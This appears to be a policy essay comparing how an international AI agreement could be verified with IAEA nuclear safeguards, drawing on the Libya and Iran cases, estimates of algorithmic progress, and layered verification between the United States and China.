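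Nuclear inspectors usually have some time to react after a theft. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium in used fuel into bomb components takes one to three months. A stolen model, by contrast, works as soon as someone loads it onto suitable chips. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement much like the reference rule used here and concludes that detecting a forbidden run after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

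### Work done before the inspectors arrived

Inspectors would also miss a model that a state trained before monitoring began and kept. The imaginary site with 100,000 chips needs less than three days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so sensors installed a week late could miss two such runs. By then the chips would have overwritten their memory.

Libya shows that what inspectors can learn about the past can be limited even when a state cooperates. In December 2003, it gave up a secret nuclear weapons program that had lasted about two decades. It then gave inspectors prompt access to places, information and people, beyond what the Additional Protocol required. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports that some parts of the program were still impossible to reconstruct fully, because Libya had worked in secret and few documents existed.

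In the report, Libya's account of its later centrifuge purchases was "consistent" with the evidence, which included equipment, environmental samples, interviews, and payment and shipping records. Its account of the earliest centrifuge work was only "not inconsistent", meaning that inspectors had too little information to confirm it but no credible evidence against it. Most claims about old training runs would probably fall into this weaker category, because training a forbidden model leaves no contamination on a chip, though electricity bills and staff might help.

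Deleted records cause a similar problem even after monitoring starts, because the operator controls the storage. An inspectorate that already holds the hashes will notice that a file is missing, but it can't recover the file's contents from its hash.

### Ideas, answers and purposes

Some of the most valuable results of AI research leave no large file. A researcher who learns that a certain way of filtering data halves the cost of training can explain it in conversation, or take a job elsewhere and use it there. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban some research for this reason and enforce the ban through methods such as interviews and whistleblowers. The chip checks that Baker and colleagues describe are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so by design they don't cover the small experiments where many such ideas start.

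Developers can also train one model on the answers of another, a method known as distillation. It is cheap compared with the original training. Suppose an existing model with 70 billion weights learns from a million answers of 4,000 tokens each. By the usual formula, this takes:

6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is well below the 10²² FLOP at which the draft treaty starts requiring approval, and 16 H100s could do it in about three days. The student won't learn everything the teacher can do, but it can gain abilities that would have cost far more to develop from scratch. At the teacher's data center, the work is ordinary inference and passes every check. The developer might buy the answers through a customer account in another country. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an April 2026 newsletter on whether Chinese companies and developers of open models can compete with the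 leaders through distillation and talent. Those are the two channels a chip inspector is least likely to notice.

Finally, inspectors cannot see what people do with a permitted model. A request to find security flaws in a program might come from its owner or from someone planning to attack it, and the chips do the same calculation for both. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched. The IAEA classes uranium enriched to less than 20% as "indirect use" material, because a state would have to enrich it further for a weapon. There is no such scale for a model's answers. Daley also points out that a single cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programs. An inspector who read every prompt would learn many secrets and might still have to guess at the purpose.

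### What better tools could change

Some of these facts will stay hidden however good the instruments become, because the place an inspector examines would look the same whether or not they were true. Others leave evidence that inspectors can't yet collect reliably, or could collect only if they were present at the time. More money and engineering would help inspectors establish the facts in the table's last column, but not those in the middle one.

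| Blind spot | What a site inspection can never establish | What better tools or earlier monitoring could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Copies held elsewhere | How many copies exist | Whether a copy left after guards and sensors were in place |
| Runs finished before monitoring | What the chips computed, if no record survives | Whether old bills, purchases and staff accounts fit the declared history |
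| Deleted records | What they contained, if no copy survives | That a record is missing, and roughly when it disappeared |
| Insights carried by people | Everything a researcher knows | Whether a later declared run uses a forbidden method |
| Training on another model's answers | What a buyer does with the answers | Whether someone is collecting answers in bulk, and whether monitored chips are training on them |
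| Use of a permitted model | What the user intends | Which prompts the model received, at a cost to privacy |

The last column is still very useful, because if guards can show that a new model never left the building, there are no copies elsewhere to count. But showing this requires an unbroken record from the start of training, since someone could copy the model many times in a single unguarded hour.

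### Weapon designs are information too

Defenders of the comparison with nuclear safeguards can reply that the IAEA has had a similar blind spot for decades, since weapon designs are also information. Article 18 of the IAEA's model text defines the fuel-cycle research that states must declare. The definition covers conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors, critical facilities (very low-power test reactors), reprocessing and some kinds of waste. It doesn't include weapon design, so a team that simulates bombs on a computer, with no nuclear material, has nothing to declare under that article.

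Warhead designs have spread in much the way people fear model weights will. Libya bought a nearly complete set of warhead blueprints from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, Albright (2008) reports that in 2004 investigators found more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted files on computers belonging to three of Khan's associates. The files were about a thousandth of the size of the model above and included designs for smaller and more advanced warheads than Libya's. The Swiss government later ordered the files destroyed. A senior IAEA official doubted that the three men had the only copies, and asked how anyone could recover the designs without knowing who had them.

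Yet Libya never came close to having a bomb. It told the IAEA that it hadn't worked on the design, and the IAEA found no sign that it had. It had also produced no enriched uranium. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that the IAEA concentrates on tracking material largely because getting it is the hardest step, while designing and assembling a bomb is relatively simple. Baker also finds no known major failure of inspections under the Additional Protocol, though few known attempts at serious violations have tested them. Inspectors can therefore miss some activity, as long as they can watch a step that every violator has to take.

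The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also tried to cover weapon design. Its Section T banned Iran from using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices, and from several related activities (Brookings, *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work*). Other sections committed Iran to submit declarations or give access, but Section T didn't mention the IAEA. When asked in 2017 whether the agency could verify Section T, its director general, Yukiya Amano, answered, "Our tools are limited" (VietNamNet, *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal*). Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA official, thought such work would be "extremely difficult to verify" because it involves nothing nuclear and has no easy signature (The Algemeiner).

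Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, was more confident, reporting that the IAEA believed it could fulfill 90 to 95% of its Section T duties under the Additional Protocol, and that none of the doubtful cases had yet come up. That figure describes how much of the job the IAEA thought it had the powers to do, not its chance of catching a physicist with a simulation on a laptop. The IAEA wanted Iran to declare its past work and wanted the parties to list exactly which equipment would cause concern. Blanc thought that any declaration would be incomplete and misleading, and that an exact list might encourage Iran to use equipment just below the limits. An AI agreement that tried to list forbidden algorithms would have the same problem.

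The nuclear precedent shows that an inspectorate can be useful without controlling information, but it fits training methods much better than weights. A state that steals a warhead design still has to make the plutonium, which inspectors watch, whereas stealing weights lets it skip the training run that data-center inspectors would watch. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, cites a similar warning by Sastry and colleagues that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

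### Controlling the chips that run a copied model

A stolen model still needs chips to run on, so inspectors could focus less on the model file and more on its use. Most of the tools for this already exist as prototypes, since the methods for checking inference are designed to show which model a chip is running.

The amount of hardware needed limits what someone can do with a copied model. Running the one-terabyte model at a reasonable speed takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus a few more for working space. Sixteen H100s, with 1,280 gigabytes in total, would be enough, and MIRI's revised draft treaty lets an operator have up to that many without registering. But 16 chips run only one copy, while the imaginary site could run 6,250. Taking away the large data centers would therefore greatly reduce the danger that a government will replace its weapons researchers with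 a huge number of AI agents, or attack thousands of networks at once. It would do less to stop someone from getting a recipe for a biological weapon, since one copy may be enough for that.

Recent models also give better answers when they use more computation on a question. Daley notes that this can add new capabilities without a new training run, which weakens a limit on training alone. But it also makes control over chips more valuable, because someone who steals a model and has only a few chips can't get its best answers very often.

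This defense weakens as better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Estimates of the yearly reduction, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the "compute efficiency gain", differ enormously. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects several low estimates. Epoch AI found that the training computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year, and in 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a factor of about 4 a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a far higher figure by tracking the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training computation so far. Averaging across the levels, with admittedly subjective weights, gives a factor of about 60 a year, while the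 median is 16. A measure of catching up probably includes some of the benefit of distillation, since later models can learn from earlier ones. It is therefore more relevant to an inspectorate worried about followers, but also more uncertain.

The next table shows when a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be trained within the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Yearly reduction | FLOP needed after one year | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
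|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 years |

These rates come from an industry that is free to do research and has more chips every year. A ban on some of that research might slow progress considerably. Scher and colleagues still expect that by the time their treaty took effect, models trained at its limit would be more capable than today's models of that size, potentially much more.

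Running a model is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Prices also reflect competition and cheaper chips, so *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) covers only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and removes the effect of falling hardware prices. It estimates that the number of operations needed for a given problem falls about threefold each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar at 49%. Together, these rates would cut the hardware cost of a fixed task from $1 million to about $220,000 in one year and $50,000 in two.

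In 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. Nobody needs to steal weights to get a capable model, because the best open-weight models since January 2026 have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI's index of capabilities. An inspectorate could not track every copy of a published file or every gaming card.

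How much this matters depends on what governments fear. If they fear a rival's lead, inspecting large data centers would still help them monitor it, because the computation used to train leading models grows fivefold a year and a rival with such data centers will stay well ahead of someone with a gaming card. But if they fear a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to design a pathogen, controlling large clusters may help for only a year or two after the first model reaches it.

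Inspectors could then try to test what a model can do, whatever its size. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains that this is harder than measuring isotopes because an evaluation can show that a model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one. A laboratory can identify enriched uranium on a swipe sample without knowing how to build a good centrifuge, but an evaluator who knows less than the model's developers may never think of the question that would reveal what the model can do.

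## From inspection findings to a judgement about compliance

Neither nuclear inspectors nor AI evaluators can prove that something is absent. But every year the IAEA publishes a conclusion about nearly every state it inspects, and words it to claim no more than its inspectors could check.

### The IAEA's yearly conclusions

Analysts go through all the information about a state, looking for signs that declared material has gone missing or that the state has material or activities it never declared. How much they can conclude depends on what the state's agreements let inspectors look for. The IAEA reported these results for the 190 states it inspected in 2024:

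| Agreements in force | States | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Full safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation still under way | 61 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Full safeguards agreement without an Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
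| Agreements covering particular items (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 | The items covered remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary agreements of the five nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or had left safeguards by the agreed route |
| An outdated agreement for states with little or no nuclear material | 15 | None |

The conclusion in the first row is called the broader conclusion. It means the IAEA found no sign of diversion or of anything undeclared, so it covers whether the state's declarations are complete as well as correct. Morocco received it for the first time in 2024.

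A lot of work goes into these sentences. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the totals for 2025: nearly 3,000 verification visits, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 cameras, more than 2,800 satellite images and more than 24,000 checked seals.

The narrower conclusion can be true of a state that is hiding something. Iran must have been one of the 31 states in the third row, because it had no Protocol in force and its nuclear program, which included enrichment plants and a power reactor, was far too large for the last row. So the IAEA concluded that Iran's declared material had stayed in peaceful use in 2024, while telling its Board about uranium at places Iran had never declared. The two statements don't conflict, because undeclared material can't go missing from the declared stock.

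The United States and China are in the fifth row, where the IAEA's conclusion covers only selected facilities. An AI inspectorate would try to reach a judgment about their data centers that nuclear inspectors don't try to reach about their nuclear programs.

### Uranium at three places in Iran

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the Protocol voluntarily until February 2006 and again from January 2016 under the nuclear deal. In 2019, the IAEA asked Iran about possible undeclared work at four places. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes what followed.

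Inspectors used complementary access at three of the four places. They saw no point in visiting the fourth, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had leveled it in 2003 and 2004.

Turquzabad was an open-air warehouse in Tehran. From early November 2018, satellite images showed workers scraping and landscaping the ground. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and still found several kinds of processed uranium, including low-enriched particles with traces of uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors.

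The IAEA believes Iran ran a small plant at Varamin between 1999 and 2003 that processed uranium ore and converted it into other forms. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004. Samples from August 2020, about 16 years later, still contained uranium particles consistent with that work.

Marivan was an explosives test site. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, write that Iran hastily razed the support buildings after the IAEA first asked for access in 2019. Inspectors didn't get in until August 2020, at least seven months later, although the Protocol normally requires access on 24 hours' notice. They couldn't enter the control bunker, which Iran later demolished, but they found uranium particles at the site too.

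The IAEA had a separate reason for doubt from nuclear material accounting. At a declared laboratory in Tehran, the material balance for experiments with uranium metal between 1995 and 2000 had a gap too large to be measurement error. The IAEA thinks the experiments produced about 10 kg of undeclared metal, and that Iran used some of it at Lavisan-Shian to make neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA can't tell whether that uranium is still missing, was used up, or was mixed with declared material.

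### What the particles proved

The particles proved that processed uranium had been at three places where Iran had declared none, but they didn't show how much there had been or where it was now. Drawing on everything the agency knew, IAEA director general Grossi said in the June 2025 *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the three places had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. But he couldn't say whether the material was still outside safeguards.

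The IAEA also could not make Iran explain the particles. In June 2023, Iran said it had exhausted its efforts to find out where the particles at Varamin and Turquzabad came from, and denied any nuclear work or storage at either site. The IAEA believes some containers left Turquzabad intact in 2018 for an unknown location. Iran says workers dismantled all of them on the spot, but by early 2025 it had not provided the details it had promised.

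The IAEA stopped pursuing two of the four cases. Iran offered a possible explanation for the particles at Marivan. At Lavisan-Shian, the IAEA decided that further efforts were unlikely to produce results. It called both matters "no longer outstanding" but didn't change its view of what Iran had done at either site. Albright and colleagues stress that "no longer outstanding" doesn't mean resolved. An AI inspectorate would need a similar category for cases where an operator has erased the evidence. If it had to choose between "violation" and "no violation", an operator that deleted the evidence thoroughly could receive a finding of "no violation".

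Iran also made inspections harder in lawful ways. On February 23, 2021, it stopped applying the Protocol, and inspectors have had no complementary access since. In September 2023, it withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors, which its safeguards agreement allowed. It also used less lawful methods, and the IAEA obtained conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired confidential agency documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask.

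The Board found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025, six years and four months after inspectors took the first samples at Turquzabad. If the computation needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year, the lowest rate in the earlier table, then after a delay that long a developer could match the result of a forbidden training run with about a thousandth of the original computation.

### The attacks and the lost record

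On the day of the Board's finding, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the bombing on June 22, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors.

Until then, the IAEA had what it calls continuity of knowledge about the stockpile, an unbroken record, kept up with seals, cameras and regular visits, that lets inspectors vouch for material without measuring all of it again. The IAEA's last estimate of the stockpile included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. That contains as much as 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that counts as a significant quantity. The IAEA tries to detect diversion of such material within a month.

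Inspectors could close much of this gap in the record if Iran let them back in, because they could weigh and measure the uranium it showed them. If they accounted for all of the uranium, most of the doubt would go. A similar gap in the record of a model's weights would be permanent, because finding the original file would not show whether anyone had copied it.

Inspections recovered briefly. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. A second IAEA report, also titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), lists visits that autumn to the Bushehr power plant and four undamaged facilities in Tehran. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on November 20. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, and the IAEA stopped its work in Iran until a visit to Bushehr in early June.

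On September 9, 2026, the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to the Associated Press article *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (Liechtenstein, 2026). Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any action by the Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore calls action unlikely. The previous referral, in 2006, led to sanctions.

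By late November, the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency talks on monitoring couldn't proceed while the American president was threatening more attacks. Inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter.

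In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador Najafi (2026) argues that the attacks made safe access "materially impossible" and that treaty law allows a state to suspend duties it can't perform. He also says the IAEA has never reported the diversion of even one gram of material in Iran.

The argument about safety has some force. Nobody could have inspected those sites during the bombing, and the attacks interrupted the record of the stockpile. But *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany quoted Grossi as saying that no technical reason now prevented inspectors from returning. Iran had also left questions about undeclared uranium unanswered for years before the first attack. The argument about the missing gram concerns diversion, which refers to declared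 material, but the dispute began with uranium that Iran hadn't declared.

When a state shuts inspectors out, the IAEA can still use satellite images. In February 2026, they showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. In North Korea, a steam plant ran almost continuously, and from this and other signs the IAEA concluded that a laboratory was probably separating plutonium. A data center's cooling equipment could similarly indicate whether the site was running, but not what it was computing.

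### Six layers of evidence for AI

An AI inspectorate would also have to combine incomplete evidence from several sources. In 2025, Baker, Kulp and colleagues proposed six overlapping methods, meant to keep the whole system working if one fails. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. The other three are the whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work described earlier. Baker and colleagues call the six largely independent, but note that some of the technology has yet to be built or tested against serious attempts to defeat it.

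The independence matters a great deal. If three layers each miss 30% of violations and their failures are unrelated, the share that all three miss is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%

If they always fail together, the three miss 30%, exactly as many as one would. Real layers would fall somewhere in between. Suppose that in 10% of violations, the operator has a trick that defeats all three layers at once, such as a stolen copy of the inspection plan. Each layer must then miss about 22% of the remaining violations for its overall rate to stay at 30%. The share that all three miss becomes:

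0.10 + 0.90 × 0.222³ ≈ 0.11, or 11%

That is four times as many as before. Adding three more layers with the same weakness would reduce it only to 10%, while adding one layer unaffected by the trick would reduce it to 3.3%. An inspectorate should therefore choose a new layer mainly for how much its weaknesses differ from those of the existing layers, even if another layer would catch more violations by itself.

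In Iran, the samples, the satellite images and the material balance depended on different things, and the landscaping at Turquzabad did not defeat any of them. But regular visits, seals and new measurements all required access to the sites, so the IAEA lost all three at once in June 2025. An undeclared data center could similarly defeat several of an AI inspectorate's verification layers at once. Chips missing from the inventory would have no monitoring devices attached, and nobody would request signed reports from them. Only the layers that depend on people would still work, and at a small site few people would know enough to report it.

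More layers also produce more false alarms. If each of six layers raises a false alarm about an honest country in one year out of 20, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 26%. If the inspectorate reported a violation only when at least two layers agreed, the chance of a false accusation would fall to about 3% a year. It would still catch about 99% of violations, even if each layer missed 30% of them. These figures assume that the layers' failures are unrelated. Two layers with the same flaw would raise the same false alarm, and an honest country might have trouble proving that the two alarms were not independent evidence.

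Nobody has measured these rates for a real system. Even for the best signature check described earlier, a researcher tested only one chip, and no government was trying to defeat the check.

### Arms control between rivals

Panda and McKeon (2026) object that the nuclear comparison uses the wrong precedent. IAEA safeguards check civilian programs inside states, most of which have promised never to build nuclear weapons. A deal between the United States and China would be arms control between rivals, both of which already have the technology and intend to keep it.

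A strong objection to copying the IAEA as an institution is that the new body could lack neutral members. The IAEA's judgments carry weight partly because a board of 35 countries considers them, and most of those countries are not party to any particular dispute. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the body that judges compliance, so every contested finding would pit one against the other. Each government would probably reach its own conclusion from the shared evidence, and neither could expect the Security Council to act, because both have a veto.

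The objection applies less strongly to the inspectors' methods. Random sampling, seals and managed access can help rivals check each other, and a rival has more reason than an international official to look hard. Reciprocity also provides some enforcement, because if the United States turned Chinese inspectors away, it could expect China to respond promptly by turning away American ones.

The Safe AI Forum paper of November 2026 is about this relationship, and its authors come from both countries. Shih and colleagues' three approaches are meant to complement each other, like Baker and colleagues' layers. For example, proofs of inference like FlashProve could show that a model generated certain replies, but people would still have to look for undeclared sites.

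Testing seems the most urgent of the next steps that Shih and colleagues propose. If American and Chinese engineers jointly tried to defeat the same equipment, both governments would learn how often each layer fails and whether the layers fail together. The engineers could run these tests on a few racks of ordinary chips, before any treaty exists and without seeing each other's models.

### How much secrecy a government will give up

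Daley (2026) raises a problem that better equipment may not solve, drawing on political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control agreements are so rare. A government needs to see enough of its rival's activities to be confident that the rival is complying. But the more it sees, the more it learns about weaknesses it could exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if the access one side needs for reassurance is no more than the other can safely allow. Sometimes no amount of access meets both conditions, even when both governments would be better off limiting their arms.

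Daley recalls that in 1963, while negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many inspections to allow. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a distant seismometer, so inspectors would have had to visit some suspicious sites. The Soviet Union would accept three visits a year, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

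Three and seven visits a year seem close enough for a compromise. Suppose one of 50 suspicious tremors a year was a bomb test, and inspectors had no idea which. Three visits would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven a 14% chance. Inspectors could have improved those odds by picking the most suspicious tremors. But the Soviet government saw each visit as an opportunity for spying, and the American government had to persuade a skeptical Senate.

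The likely reply to Coe and Vaynman is that new methods can give AI inspectors more assurance for each secret exposed. Hashes, proofs and guarded clusters can each confirm something about a model without revealing its weights, and nuclear inspectors in 1963 had nothing comparable. These methods could make an agreement possible where the argument would otherwise rule one out.

Cryptographic methods help most with declared work. They can't replace a physical search of a military base to check that it has no hidden cluster. Governments would therefore most resist inspections that look for undeclared sites, and finding such sites was also the main purpose of the Additional Protocol. Governments could exempt some bases, as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty exempted underground tests, but a forbidden training run could then be moved to an exempt base.

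### Findings that did not prevent a war

Brundage (2025) defends the comparison with the IAEA but admits that credible findings didn't prevent war in Iran. Inspectors had established a good deal about Iran's past program and measured nearly all of its most highly enriched uranium. The bombing began the day after the Board's decision. Governments with the same reports still disagreed about what to do, and two of them attacked.

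The IAEA's inspectors can fairly say that their job is to supply facts and that decisions about war belong to governments. A state deciding whether to join an AI agreement will still ask what happens to the information afterward. An Iranian official might well conclude that declaring the Isfahan plant brought no protection, since bombs fell on the tunnels where diplomats believe the plant is. Iran now asks the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential, and complains that the United States is offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program.

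Satellites can already find large data centers, so declaring their locations reveals less. Declaring a small or military site would be more sensitive, because it could give an enemy a location it didn't have.

An agreement could also settle some consequences before anyone is accused. The 2015 nuclear deal included a "snapback" procedure, which restored suspended UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could not prevent their return. The sanctions returned this way in 2025, but Russia and China refuse to recognize them. In an AI treaty, a refused inspection could automatically stop deliveries of new chips until inspectors got in. Governments might be more willing to use this penalty than an air strike because it would be much milder.

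### States that stay outside

A state can also avoid an unfavorable judgment by never accepting the inspections that might lead to one. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and Saudi Arabia, which plans to build nuclear power reactors, hasn't brought one into force. In 2024, it gave up the simplified arrangement for states with little or no nuclear material, so the IAEA can now apply ordinary safeguards there. But inspectors don't have the Protocol's right to complementary access, and they can conclude at most that the declared material is in peaceful use.

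Iran, by contrast, applied the Protocol for years and then stopped. Yet the IAEA has the same problem with both countries, and says it can give no credible assurance about undeclared activities in Iran until Iran applies the Protocol again. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) calls on Iran to resume applying the Protocol and to ratify it, but cannot require Iran to do either.

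An AI agreement would give countries a new reason not to join. If the United States and China limited training at home, a company could rent chips in a country without inspectors. Saudi Arabia wants to become a major host of AI data centers. The United States and China could respond by making inspections a condition of buying advanced chips. Only a few companies can make these chips, and while that remains true, the condition should have some force. It would not affect chips already delivered unless their owners needed the suppliers for repairs, software or replacements.
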